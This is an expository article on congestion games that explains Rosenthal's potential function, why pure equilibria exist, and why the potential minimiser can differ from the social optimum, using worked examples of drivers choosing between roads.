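# Rosenthal's potential function and the social optimum in congestion games

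## Congestion games, equilibrium and total latency

A congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share facilities that become slower or more expensive as more people use them. The standard example is drivers choosing their own routes through a road network. Each driver wants a quick trip, but travel time depends on how many others use the same roads. The economist Robert W. Rosenthal introduced the model in two short papers published in 1973, one of them *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*. It is now a central example in algorithmic game theory, a field between computer science and economics that studies how well a system works when its users act in their own interest.

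Rosenthal's main result is that every congestion game has at least one stable outcome, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The proof uses a function now called Rosenthal's potential. A stable outcome may still be inefficient, with drivers spending more total time on the road than necessary.

### The model

A congestion game has a finite set of players and a finite set of resources, such as stretches of road, links in a computer network or machines in a workshop. Each player has a list of available strategies, and each strategy is a set of resources. For a commuter, a strategy is the set of road segments that make up one route from home to work. Players may have different lists, since they may start and finish in different places. The resources need not form a network. The formal definition in *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Christoforidis and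 colleagues, 2026) allows a strategy to be any subset of the resources, with route choice as a special case.

A state, written s, is one choice of strategy for every player. Once the state is fixed, so is the load n_e on each resource e, which is simply the number of players using it. The latency c_e(k) is the cost that each user of resource e pays when it has k users. In a traffic model that cost is travel time. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, state the usual conditions on latencies: they are never negative, and they never fall as the load rises. A player's cost is the sum of the latencies of the resources in that player's strategy:

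C_i(s) = Σ c_e(n_e), summed over the resources e that player i uses.

This definition contains two restrictions that matter later. The latency of a resource depends on how many players use it, not on which players they are, so a lorry and a motorcycle count the same. All users of a resource also experience the same latency.

A pure Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can lower their own latency by switching strategies alone. "Pure" means that each player settles on one strategy instead of choosing at random. Checking whether a state is an equilibrium means comparing each player's current latency with what they would experience on each alternative if everyone else stayed put. The comparison has to include the player's own arrival, so a driver who moves onto a road with three cars on it experiences the latency for four. Because the definition covers only solo moves, a state can be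 an equilibrium even if two players could both gain by moving together.

Total latency, also called social cost, is the sum of all players' costs. One can add it up player by player or resource by resource, because a resource with n_e users contributes its latency n_e times:

SC(s) = Σ C_i(s) = Σ n_e c_e(n_e).

A social optimum is a state with the lowest total latency. A traffic planner who could assign every driver a route and cared only about total travel time would choose one. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, calls total latency the utilitarian objective and notes that researchers have studied other objectives. Total latency weights every driver's time equally, so a social optimum can leave some drivers with long trips.

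### Four drivers and two roads

Four drivers travel each morning from the same suburb to the same town. Road A is long and wide and always takes 9 minutes. Road B is short and narrow and takes 2k minutes when k drivers use it. Each driver picks one road, which gives sixteen states, but the travel times depend only on how many drivers pick B. When k drivers pick B, the 4 − k drivers on A spend 9 minutes each and the k drivers on B spend 2k minutes each, so their total travel time is 9(4 − k) + 2k² minutes.

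| Drivers on B (k) | Time for each driver on A | Time for each driver on B | Total latency | Can anyone gain by switching alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | none there | 36 | Yes: a driver on A goes from 9 to 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 29 | Yes: a driver on A goes from 9 to 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 26 | Yes: a driver on A goes from 9 to 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 27 | Yes: the driver on A goes from 9 to 8 |
| 4 | none there | 8 | 32 | No: a driver on B would go from 8 to 9 |

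The only equilibrium has all four drivers on road B, with a total latency of 32 minutes. Road B takes at most 8 minutes, which is quicker than road A, so each driver prefers it whatever the others do. The social optimum has two drivers on each road, with a total latency of 26 minutes.

The optimum lowers total latency but does not make every driver better off. Each driver takes 8 minutes at the equilibrium, while at the optimum the two drivers on road B take 4 and the two on road A take 9. No state of this game is better than the equilibrium for all four drivers at once, since any driver on A takes 9 minutes. Every driver could accept the optimum if they took turns, because a driver who used each road on alternate days, with two drivers on each road every day, would average 6.5 minutes instead of 8. But on any given day, either driver assigned to A could save 3 minutes by switching to B alone.

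### What Rosenthal set out to prove

The example has an equilibrium, but some games have no pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises. In rock, paper, scissors, whichever moves the two players make, at least one of them would have done better with a different move. John Nash's 1951 theorem guarantees an equilibrium for every finite game only if players may randomise, for instance by playing each of these three moves a third of the time. Such an equilibrium is an awkward prediction for traffic, because commuters would choose their routes by lot each morning and the resulting traffic would be random.

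Rosenthal set out to show that congestion games never need this device because at least one pure equilibrium always exists, whatever the network and latencies. In the companion paper, Rosenthal stated the result for the general class of games and gave two applications, road traffic and firms that share factors of production. The mathematics is the same in both, with inputs in place of roads. Each firm chooses among production processes, each process needs certain inputs, and the cost of an input depends on how many firms use it.

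If the model is relaxed slightly, a pure equilibrium may no longer exist. Rosenthal considered a taxi dispatcher who controls two vehicles and wants to minimise their total latency, while a third vehicle travels on its own account. He gave latencies for which this game has no pure equilibrium, to show how surprising the theorem is. Roughgarden describes a similar failure with two players who travel between the same two points, one carrying twice as much traffic as the other. Each player's best reply gives the other a reason to change route, and after four changes they are back where they began. The theorem therefore depends on every player counting as one unit and caring only about that unit.

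### Individual drivers and continuous traffic

Games like the four-driver example are atomic: they have finitely many players, each large enough to affect the latencies. A non-atomic game has a continuum of players, each of them negligible, and describes traffic as a flow that can divide in any proportion. An equilibrium of a non-atomic game, often called a Wardrop equilibrium, is a flow in which every route in use is at least as quick as the alternatives. Travellers compare the current latencies because no single traveller's choice changes them. Roughgarden shows that all equilibria of a non-atomic game have the same total latency, whereas two equilibria of an atomic game can have different totals. In both kinds of game, the total latency at equilibrium can exceed the optimum. If the four drivers become four units of divisible traffic, the equilibrium still puts everything on road B at a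 total of 32, while the optimum puts 2.25 units there at a total of 25.875.

Before 1973, transport researchers had mostly used the continuous version, and Rosenthal wrote partly to warn against rounding its answers to whole vehicles. In his example, six travellers leave one point for six different destinations. Each can take a private direct road, with latency 40x² when it carries traffic x, or an indirect route over a shared road, with latency 7 + x. If traffic is divisible, each traveller sends half a unit by each route. The direct road then takes 40 × ¼ = 10, the shared road carries 3 units and takes 7 + 3 = 10, and switching routes saves no time. If each traveller must take a single route, the direct road takes 40, while the shared road takes at most 13. In the only equilibrium of this atomic game, all six use the shared road, which therefore carries twice the traffic that the continuous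 model predicts.

The discrepancy seen with six players shrinks in large populations under suitable conditions. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (2020) proves that, as the number of players grows without limit and the weight of each goes to zero, the equilibrium flows of the atomic games converge to the Wardrop equilibria of a non-atomic game. The continuous model therefore describes a motorway at rush hour reasonably well, but it is a poor fit for a few delivery firms with large fleets.

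### Two measures of the loss

The price of anarchy of a game is the total latency of its worst equilibrium divided by that of its social optimum. For a class of games, it is the largest such ratio. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed it in *Worst-case equilibria* (2009; first presented at a conference in 1999) as a measure of how well a system performs when its users do not cooperate. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium.

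The four-driver game has only one equilibrium, so both ratios equal 32/26, or about 1.23. The drivers spend 23 per cent more time on the road than they would at the optimum.

The price of anarchy and the price of stability can differ when a game has several equilibria. A two-traveller game that Rosenthal used for another purpose is an example. Both travellers start at the same point, and each takes road 1 or road 2. The latency of each road is the square of its load, so it is 1 for a lone traveller and 4 for each of two. The second traveller also has an extra latency of 1 after road 2 because of where that traveller is going. If the first traveller takes road 1 and the second takes road 2, their latencies are 1 and 2, for a total of 3. This is an equilibrium because either traveller would have a latency of 4 after switching roads. If they swap roads, each has a latency of 1, for a total of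 2, which is both an equilibrium and the social optimum. The game's price of anarchy is therefore 3/2, and its price of stability is 1.

Which ratio is more useful depends on how the players make their choices. The price of anarchy gives a guarantee about every equilibrium, so it suits situations where nobody coordinates the players. The price of stability suits a planner who can recommend a state but cannot enforce it. According to Chen and Roughgarden (2006), in *Network Design with Weighted Players*, Schulz and Stier Moses were the first to study the price of stability. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues named it in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, where they had in mind network protocols that propose a route to each user, who can accept or refuse it. Such a proposal would lose no efficiency for the two travellers. It would not help the four drivers,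 because they would abandon any proposal except the one that puts them all on road B.

Both measures came decades after Rosenthal's theorem, which concerned only whether equilibria exist. Anshelevich and colleagues observe that Rosenthal did not address how good the equilibria are compared with a central optimum, though he did remark, without pursuing the point, that the solution of the continuous model does not in general minimise the sum of travel times.

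An example with four drivers shows the puzzle behind that remark. They all start on road A and move one at a time, each switching only to save time. The first two moves reduce total latency from 36 to 29 and then to 26. The third driver saves 3 minutes by moving, but the total rises to 27. The fourth saves 1 minute, the total rises to 32, and the drivers stop there. Every move saved time for the driver who made it, but the last two increased the total, so total latency cannot be what these moves are reducing. Rosenthal's proof nevertheless depends on a single quantity, the same for all the players, that falls with every move. It remains to identify that quantity and explain why it differs from total latency.

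## Rosenthal's potential and the proof that it tracks each player's cost

The quantity that falls with every move is Rosenthal's potential. For a state s in which resource e has load n_e, its value is

Φ(s) = Σ_e [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(n_e)].

Each resource contributes to the potential its latency for one user, plus its latency for two users, and so on up to its current load, or zero if no one uses it.

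The formula is easier to remember if we imagine the players entering an empty system one at a time. Φ is the sum of the latencies they find on arrival, with each player counting themselves as a user. These latencies are not updated when later players slow earlier ones down. On road B of the four-driver example, where k drivers take 2k minutes, the first arrival finds a latency of 2, the second 4 and the third 6. Three drivers on road B therefore add 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 to the potential, but they add 18 to total latency, because all three take 6 minutes. The order of arrival does not affect Φ, since three users of road B contribute 2, 4 and 6 whoever comes first.

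For the four drivers, who start on road A and move to road B one by one, the potential is as follows.

| Drivers on B | Payments on A | Payments on B | Potential Φ | Time saved by the driver who just moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 | no move yet |
| 1 | 27 | 2 | 29 | 7 (from 9 to 2) |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 5 (from 9 to 4) |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 21 | 3 (from 9 to 6) |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 (from 9 to 8) |

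The potential falls by 7, 5, 3 and 1, exactly the latency each driver saves by moving. It falls even on the last two moves, which raise total latency.

### The proof

Suppose player i switches from strategy S to strategy T while the other players keep theirs, changing the state from s to s′. Let n_e be the load on resource e in s.

On a resource that belongs to S but not to T, the load drops from n_e to n_e − 1, so the bracket for that resource loses its last term, c_e(n_e). On a resource that belongs to T but not to S, the load rises to n_e + 1, and the bracket gains a new term, c_e(n_e + 1). All other resources keep their loads, so their brackets cancel in the subtraction. What remains is

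Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = Σ c_e(n_e + 1) over the resources joined − Σ c_e(n_e) over the resources left.

Now take the player's own cost. Before the switch, player i pays c_e(n_e) on every resource in S. Afterwards, the player pays c_e(n_e + 1) on each resource joined, and still pays c_e(n_e) on any resource that S and T share. If both routes cross the same bridge, for example, the bridge carries as many cars as before and takes as long. The shared resources cancel again, and the change in cost is the same expression:

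Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = C_i(s′) − C_i(s).

A shorter proof adds the players one at a time and records each player's cost on arrival, given the players already present. Rosenthal's potential is the sum of these arrival costs. The sum does not depend on the order of arrival, so let player i arrive last. No one arrives later to add congestion, so player i's arrival cost equals the player's actual cost in the state. If player i then switches strategy, the other players' arrival costs stay the same, and the potential changes by exactly the difference between player i's two costs.

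The switch may also speed up drivers on the roads that player i leaves and slow down drivers on the roads that player i joins, but the equation does not include these changes.

### What the equation implies about equilibria

A player can lower their cost by switching alone exactly when the switch lowers Φ, so a state is an equilibrium if and only if no single player's switch lowers Φ. Every state that minimises Φ is therefore an equilibrium. Such a state exists because the game has finitely many states, so every congestion game has a pure equilibrium. Players who keep making improving moves one at a time must eventually stop, because each move lowers Φ and Φ takes only finitely many values.

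Rosenthal argued by contradiction. If some traveller could save time by switching paths in a state that minimises the potential, the switch would lower the potential below its minimum, which is impossible. He pointed out that the argument does not assume that latencies are non-negative or non-decreasing. The theorem therefore also covers resources that become cheaper as more people use them, such as the network links studied by Anshelevich and colleagues, where users split a fixed cost.

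An equilibrium, however, need not minimise the potential. Rosenthal showed this with the two travellers from the previous section, who each choose between two roads with squared latencies, so the game has four states. The second traveller's extra latency of 1 after road 2 counts as a third resource, a stretch of road that nobody else uses.

| First traveller | Second traveller | Costs (first, second) | Total latency | Potential Φ | Equilibrium? |
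|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road 1 | Road 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | Yes |
| Road 2 | Road 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Yes |
| Road 1 | Road 1 | 4, 4 | 8 | 1 + 4 = 5 | No |
| Road 2 | Road 2 | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | No |

If the first traveller alone switched roads from the state in the first row, the potential would rise from 3 to 6. If the second alone switched, it would rise to 5. The state is therefore an equilibrium, even though its potential is above the minimum of 2. To reach the better equilibrium, both travellers would have to switch at the same time. The state in the second row has both the lowest potential and the lowest total latency, but these minima don't always coincide. In the four-driver game, the potential is lowest with everyone on road B, which is not the social optimum.

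### Which games have an exact potential

Two decades after Rosenthal, Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley asked which other games have a function like this. In *Potential Games* (1996), they defined an exact potential as a function of the state that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. For games about costs, "cost" replaces "payoff" in this definition.

A game has at most one exact potential, apart from an added constant. Any state can be reached from any other by switching players one at a time, and the players' costs determine how much the potential changes at each step. Its value in one state therefore determines its value in every other. Adding a constant does not change which states minimise the potential, so all exact potentials of a game have the same minimisers. A planner who dislikes the minimisers of Φ cannot get better ones by choosing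 a different exact potential.

Monderer and Shapley's second result is a test for whether a game has an exact potential. Two players switch strategies one after the other, then switch back in the same order, while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. The game is then back in its starting state, so an exact potential must be back at its starting value. The four changes in the mover's cost must therefore sum to zero in every such cycle. Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that if the changes sum to zero in every four-step cycle, the game has an exact potential. For Rosenthal's two travellers, starting from the first row of the table, the changes are +3 for the first traveller's switch, −4 for the second's, +3 for the first's return and −2 for the second's return, which sum to zero.

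The test also shows that some games unrelated to traffic have potentials. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to confess. Suppose both serve one year if neither confesses and two years if both do, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves three. Each suspect then saves one year by confessing, whatever the other does. The four changes are −1, −1, +1 and +1, which sum to zero, so an exact potential exists. It falls by 1 with each confession.

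Monderer and Shapley proved in their third theorem that every finite game with an exact potential is isomorphic to a congestion game. This means that each player's strategies can be relabeled as sets of resources without changing any player's cost in any state.

The resources can be built directly. Let P be the exact potential, and split each player's cost into P plus a remainder. The remainder cannot depend on the player's own strategy, because a switch changes the player's cost and P by the same amount. To reproduce P, create one resource for each state of the game, and let each strategy include the resources for all states in which the player chooses it. Set each resource's latency to the value of P at its state if every player uses it, and to zero otherwise. Only the resource for the actual state has every player on it, so these resources add P to each player's cost.

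The remainder needs a second set of resources, one for each player and each combination of the other players' strategies. That player always uses the resource, and any other player uses it exactly when their strategy differs from the one the combination assigns them. Each player is therefore alone on exactly one of the resources created for them, the one for the combination the others are playing. A resource's latency is the player's remainder for that combination when it has one user, and zero when it has more.

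Some of these latencies may be negative or may fall as the load rises, so the resulting game may not resemble a road network. Both the theorem and Rosenthal's proof allow such latencies. The theorem implies that only congestion games, in this broad sense, have exact potentials, so any proof that relies on an exact potential applies only to congestion games.

None of this explains what the potential means to the players. Monderer and Shapley asked what firms competing in a single market are jointly trying to maximise if they behave as though they were maximising one function together. They said they had no answer, though they thought the potential might help predict which of several equilibria people reach in experiments. The potential equals the sum of the costs that drivers would face on arrival if they arrived one at a time, but this does not answer the question either, because no driver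 in the model bears that total or cares about it.

### The potential for continuous traffic

Transport economists already had a version of the potential for divisible traffic. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten (1955) developed it in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, which first appeared as a report of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in 1956 as a book. Rosenthal cited the book as an example of the usual approach. For a flow that puts an amount x_e of traffic on each road, the potential is

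Φ(x) = Σ_e ∫ c_e(t) dt, with each integral running from 0 to x_e.

The continuous potential applies the same sum to very small arrivals. Each small amount of traffic incurs the latency at the moment it joins the road, so the total is the area under the latency curve up to the current load. Rosenthal observed that the discrete and continuous potentials agree if the continuous latencies are suitable step functions that stay constant between whole numbers of users.

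Every minimiser of this integral is a Wardrop equilibrium if the latencies are continuous. Moving a small amount δ of traffic from one route to another changes the potential by about δ times the difference between the two routes' latencies. If some traffic were using a route slower than an alternative, shifting a little of it to the alternative would lower the potential, so the flow would not be a minimiser.

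For continuous traffic the converse also holds, as long as latencies never fall with load. Let x be an equilibrium flow and y any other flow that makes the same trips. If the load on a road is higher in y than in x, the extra traffic pays at least c_e(x_e) per unit, because latencies do not fall. If the load is lower, the traffic taken away was paying at most c_e(x_e) per unit. Either way, the integral for that road changes by at least c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e). Adding up over the roads gives

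Φ(y) − Φ(x) ≥ Σ_e c_e(x_e)(y_e − x_e).

The right-hand side is the total latency of y minus that of x, with every latency fixed at its equilibrium value. At those latencies, x sends all traffic along the quickest routes, so y's total cannot be lower and the right-hand side cannot be negative. Hence no flow has a lower potential than an equilibrium, and the minimisers and the equilibria are the same flows.

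The worse equilibrium in Rosenthal's two-traveller example disappears when traffic is divisible. In that equilibrium, the second traveller's route, road 2 and the stretch after it, has a total latency of 2, while road 1 has a latency of 1. The traveller doesn't switch because doing so would raise road 1's latency to 4. A traveller who could split would send a small part of the traffic by road 1, raising its latency only slightly above 1. Rosenthal noted that only the better equilibrium solves the continuous problem.

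Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004) traced the book's influence in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*. The book's model was more general than the one above, since it let the number of trips respond to congestion. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proposed no method for solving it because they judged the computers of the time too primitive. The book received eight favourable reviews, but according to Boyce and colleagues none of the reviewers recognised the importance of turning traffic equilibrium into a minimisation problem, and researchers took more than a decade to notice it. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten compared this approach to mechanics, where an object at rest often sits at the lowest point of some energy function.

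### Where exactness fails

The proof of exactness assumes that every player adds one unit to the load. Suppose a lorry has a weight of 2 and a car has a weight of 1, and each of two identical roads takes w² minutes when it carries a total weight of w. Each minute adds 2 to the lorry's cost and 1 to the car's. Both start on road A. The lorry moves to road B, and its cost falls from 2 × 9 = 18 to 2 × 4 = 8. The car follows, and its cost rises from 1 to 9. The lorry then returns to A, and its cost again falls from 18 to 8. The car follows, and its cost again rises from 1 to 9. The changes of −10, +8, −10 and +8 sum to −4 even though both vehicles are back where they began, so this game has no exact potential. If each road takes w minutes instead of w², the changes are −2, +2, −2 and +2, which sum to zero.

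As Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026) recount in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, Harks, Klimm and Möhring showed that games with players of unequal weight are guaranteed a potential only if latencies are affine (a constant plus a multiple of the load) or exponential. With other latencies, the game may not even have a pure equilibrium, as in Roughgarden's example with two players of unequal size. The players' cost-reducing moves in that game form a cycle, so it has no potential, because no function can fall at each step of a cycle and still return to its starting value.

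Dupont and colleagues then ask when a potential exists for a continuum of players who differ in how much congestion they cause. Their test resembles the four-step cycle, in that a potential exists exactly when the cost changes sum to zero around every closed triangle of states. This condition holds if latencies depend only on how many players choose each resource, and the potential is then the integral from the 1950s. It generally fails when players contribute unequally to congestion, even if each player is negligible.

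The failure is mild when a single number, such as total vehicle weight, summarises the congestion on each resource. If a small group of lorries that counts double switches to a cheaper choice, the integral changes by twice its members' saving. This change no longer equals each player's change in cost, but it has the same sign, and multiplying each player's costs by that player's contribution to congestion makes the two equal. Rescaling a player's costs does not alter which choice is cheapest, so minimising the integral still finds an equilibrium. In general, no such rescaling works when congestion depends on two or more separate quantities. Dupont and colleagues give the example of electric cars that choose among charging stations and need different amounts of energy. They use a fixed-point theorem to prove that a pure equilibrium still exists, because they have no function to minimise.

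Players may also differ in how much they mind congestion. Suppose that sharing either of two identical roads adds the equivalent of 1 minute to a patient driver's cost and 3 minutes to a nervous driver's. Both start on road A. The patient driver moves to road B and saves 1, then the nervous driver follows and loses 3. They return to A in the same order, with the same changes in cost. Both are back where they started, but the changes sum to +4 rather than 0, so there is no exact potential. A fixed personal dislike of one road would not rule out an exact potential, because it can be treated as an extra resource that nobody else uses, like the stretch that only Rosenthal's second traveller drives.

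*Congestion games with player-specific payoff functions* (1996) studies player-specific payoffs in games where each player picks one option from a common list. Every such game still has a pure equilibrium. But players who take turns making best replies may cycle, which is impossible in a game with an exact potential if each reply is a strict improvement. From any starting state, at least one sequence of best replies reaches an equilibrium, though the players may not follow it.

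In real traffic, the latency of one road can also depend on the load of another, for instance where two streams of cars meet at a junction. Boyce and colleagues explain that the minimisation approach still works if these effects are symmetric, so that an extra car on the first road delays traffic on the second by as much as an extra car on the second delays traffic on the first. A minor road that gives way to a major one violates this condition, because cars on the major road delay those on the minor road far more than the reverse. Without symmetry, one can no longer write the equilibrium conditions as a minimisation problem. From 1979 onwards, researchers turned to variational inequalities, which state the equilibrium conditions directly without requiring a potential.

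When a congestion game changes over time, a driver who switches roads today may affect the condition of the roads tomorrow, and with it everyone's later choices. In *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, Etesami (2026) considers congestion games in which each resource has a condition that evolves at random. These games have an approximate potential. When one player changes plan, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's long-run cost, to within an error α. At a minimiser of this potential, a player may still gain by switching, but never by more than α. In Etesami's bounds for players who learn only from the costs they experience, the sampling error shrinks over time, but the part due to α remains.

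## Why the lowest potential and the lowest total latency can be different states

The table below lists the potential and total latency for the four-driver game. It also shows separately how each move to road B affects the driver who moves and the drivers already on that road.

| Drivers on B (k) | Potential Φ | Total latency SC | SC − Φ | Time saved by the driver who just moved | Delay the move caused other drivers |
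|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 | no move yet | no move yet |
| 1 | 29 | 29 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 24 | 26 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 21 | 27 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 20 | 32 | 12 | 1 | 6 |

For example, the third driver to move saves 3 minutes but slows two others by 2 minutes each, so total latency rises by 1. The potential falls by 3 because it changes only by the mover's own saving. The column SC − Φ shows the accumulated delay to others, which grows by 2, then 4, then 6.

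### The delay that the potential omits

The same accounting works for any latencies. Suppose a resource has k − 1 users and one more arrives. The users' combined latency was (k − 1)c(k − 1) and is now k c(k), so total latency rises by

k c(k) − (k − 1)c(k − 1) = c(k) + (k − 1)[c(k) − c(k − 1)].

The first term on the right is the newcomer's own latency, and the second is the extra latency of the k − 1 users who were there before. The potential rises by the first term alone. Filling every resource from empty to its load n_e and adding up the second terms gives the whole difference between the two functions:

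SC(s) − Φ(s) = Σ_e Σ_{k=2}^{n_e} (k − 1)[c_e(k) − c_e(k − 1)].

The inner sum starts at 2 because the first user of a resource delays nobody. If latencies never fall as load increases, every term is zero or positive, so the potential is at most the total latency. If users split a fixed cost, each new user lowers the others' shares, so the terms are negative and the potential exceeds the total latency.

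The identity also shows how a potential minimiser can differ from a social optimum. The minimiser's potential is no higher than the optimum's and its total latency is no lower, so SC − Φ is at least as large at the minimiser as at the optimum. In the four-driver game, it is 12 at the equilibrium and 2 at the optimum. With non-decreasing latencies, a potential minimiser that is not optimal therefore always involves too much of the delay that players cause one another.

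### Pairs of drivers

The omitted delay has a simple form when every latency is a constant plus a multiple of the load, c(k) = ak + b. A lone user of such a resource has a latency of a + b, and each additional user adds a to the latency of everyone else. With n users there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the two members of each pair slow each other by a. The resource therefore contributes

n(a + b) + 2a × n(n − 1)/2 to total latency, and

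n(a + b) + a × n(n − 1)/2 to the potential.

When two drivers share a road, each delays the other. Total latency includes both delays, while the potential includes only one. On road B, a driver alone takes 2 minutes, and each other driver adds 2 minutes to that time. Without these delays, four drivers would take 8 minutes in all. They form six pairs, so the potential is 8 + 6 × 2 = 20, and the total latency is 8 + 6 × 4 = 32.

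When one driver in a pair leaves, both drivers save a delay of *a*. The potential must fall by only the leaver's saving, so it can count each pair only once.

The solo latency of a state is the sum of the latencies players would have on their chosen routes if each had the roads to themselves. For latencies of the form ak + b, the potential is the average of the solo latency and the total latency. At the optimum of the four-driver game, the solo latency is 22, the total latency is 26 and the potential is 24. At the equilibrium, they are 8, 32 and 20. Minimising the potential therefore gives too much weight to how quick a route would be when empty and too little to how crowded it is.

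The effect of a single switch follows the same pattern. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) works it out for players who each choose one resource. Let a player move from resource e, with load x, to resource f, with load y. The player's own latency changes by

a_f(y + 1) + b_f − a_e x − b_e,

while total latency changes by

a_f(2y + 1) + b_f − a_e(2x − 1) − b_e.

Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves a_f y − a_e(x − 1), which is the delay added for the y users already on the new resource minus the time saved by the x − 1 users who stay on the old one. A switch can lower total latency by more than the player saves if latency grows faster with each added user on the old resource than on the new one.

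Pairwise counting also arises outside models of roads with a fixed number of cars. *Decentralized Decision-Making among Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicles* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies vehicles that choose how to steer and accelerate. Each vehicle has its own costs, such as control effort, and further costs from being close to each of the others. If closeness costs both vehicles in a pair the same amount, the game has an exact potential. This potential includes each vehicle's own costs in full but gives the interaction costs half the weight they have in the social cost.

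The potential omits a larger share of the total latency when latencies are steeper. For example, on a road with k users and a latency of k², each user's delay can be written as k² = 1 + 3(k − 1) + (k − 1)(k − 2), which is 1 for the empty road, 3 for each other user and 2 for each pair of other users. With three users, each has a delay of 9, and the total of 27 consists of 3 from the empty road, 18 from pairs of users and 6 from the trio. The potential is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, with 3, 9 and 2 from the same sources. It again includes half of the delay from pairs, but only a third of the delay from the trio. This is one reason why the worst-case gap between the two minimisers grows with the degree of the latencies.

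### Turning one function into the other

The potential of one game is always the total latency of another. Replace each latency by its average over all loads up to the current one,

[c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(k)] / k.

Suppose each of the n players using a resource e has a latency equal to the average of c_e(1), ..., c_e(n). Their combined latency is c_e(1) + ... + c_e(n), which is the resource's contribution to the original potential, so the total latency with averaged latencies equals the original potential. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, prove this equivalence and use it to turn a method for finding states of low total latency into one for finding states of low potential. They also show that if the original latencies are non-negative and never decrease as load increases, the same is true of the averaged ones. Each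 new user then adds at least as much to a resource's combined averaged latency as the previous user did, because the k-th user adds exactly c_e(k).

For k drivers on road B, the potential adds 2 + 4 + ... + 2k, an average of k + 1 minutes per driver. Minimising the potential is therefore the same as minimising total latency on a network with milder congestion, where B takes k + 1 minutes instead of 2k. On that network, the equilibrium with all four drivers on B is optimal, with a total of 4 × 5 = 20 minutes, against 21 with three drivers on B and 24 with two.

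The reverse translation replaces each latency by the full increase in total latency that the k-th user causes,

c_e(k) + (k − 1)[c_e(k) − c_e(k − 1)].

Each marginal latency is k c_e(k) − (k − 1)c_e(k − 1), so when they are added from k = 1 to n, the intermediate terms cancel and leave n c_e(n). The potential of the new game, which uses these marginal latencies as its costs, is therefore the total latency of the old game. When one player switches in the new game, that player's cost changes by the same amount as the old game's total latency. A social optimum of the old game minimises the new game's potential, so it is an equilibrium of the new game.

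The marginal latencies on road B are 2, 6, 10 and 14. A driver on road A would still move to B as its first or second user, but not as its third, because the third would face a latency of 10 instead of 9. This leaves two drivers on each road, which is the optimum.

The two translations are inverses, since averaging the marginal latencies gives back the original latencies, and so does taking the marginal latencies of the averages.

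A planner can make users face the marginal latencies by charging each user for the second term, the delay that user causes the others. *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021) proves that, apart from rescaling, no other charge based only on a resource's own latency makes some optimum an equilibrium in every game. The proof uses a resource that k − 1 players have to use, while one more player chooses between it and an alternative. If the charge differs even slightly from the delay this player would cause the others, one can set the alternative's latency so that the player makes the wrong choice.

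For continuous traffic, integrals replace the sums, so the omitted delay on a road with load x is the integral of t c′(t) from 0 to x, where c′ is the slope of the latency curve. Wu and Möhring (2020), in *A sensitivity analysis of the PoA in non-atomic congestion games*, state that a socially optimal flow is an equilibrium for the latencies c(x) + x c′(x), and that an equilibrium flow is a social optimum for the latencies (1/x) ∫₀ˣ c(t) dt. They trace the idea to the 1956 book by Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten. If the four drivers become four units of divisible traffic, the marginal latency of road B is 4x, which equals road A's 9 minutes at x = 2.25, the optimal flow on road B.

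*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) assumes that x c′(x) never falls as the load x grows. If the latency c(x) never falls either, then the marginal latency c(x) + x c′(x) doesn't fall, so every equilibrium under marginal latencies minimises the corresponding potential and is a social optimum. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* that in an atomic game only some equilibria are guaranteed to be optimal.

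### When the two minimisers coincide

The same states minimize the potential and the total latency whenever one function is a fixed positive multiple of the other, possibly plus a constant. The simplest case is constant latencies, where players don't delay one another, every term in the difference identity is zero, and Φ = SC. In equilibrium, each player uses a strategy with the lowest latency, so every equilibrium is optimal.

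A second case is c_e(k) = a_e(k − 1) on every resource, where a_e ≥ 0 may differ between resources. A lone user pays nothing, and all latency comes from meeting other users. A resource with n users contributes a_e n(n − 1) to total latency and

a_e[0 + 1 + ... + (n − 1)] = a_e n(n − 1)/2

to the potential, so Φ = SC/2 in every state. In terms of pairs, there is nothing for the potential to count except delays within pairs, and it halves them all. The pattern continues: if every latency is a multiple of (k − 1)(k − 2), all delay comes from groups of three and Φ = SC/3.

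In this second case the potential minimiser is a social optimum, but there can also be worse equilibria. For example, suppose two players each choose X or Y, and each of the four combinations has its own resource, which both players use only when that combination occurs. The shared resource gives each player a latency of 1 if both choose X, 0 if both choose Y, and 2 if their choices differ. Both choosing X is an equilibrium with a total latency of 2, because a player who switched alone would raise their own latency from 1 to 2. The optimum, where both choose Y, has a total latency of 0.

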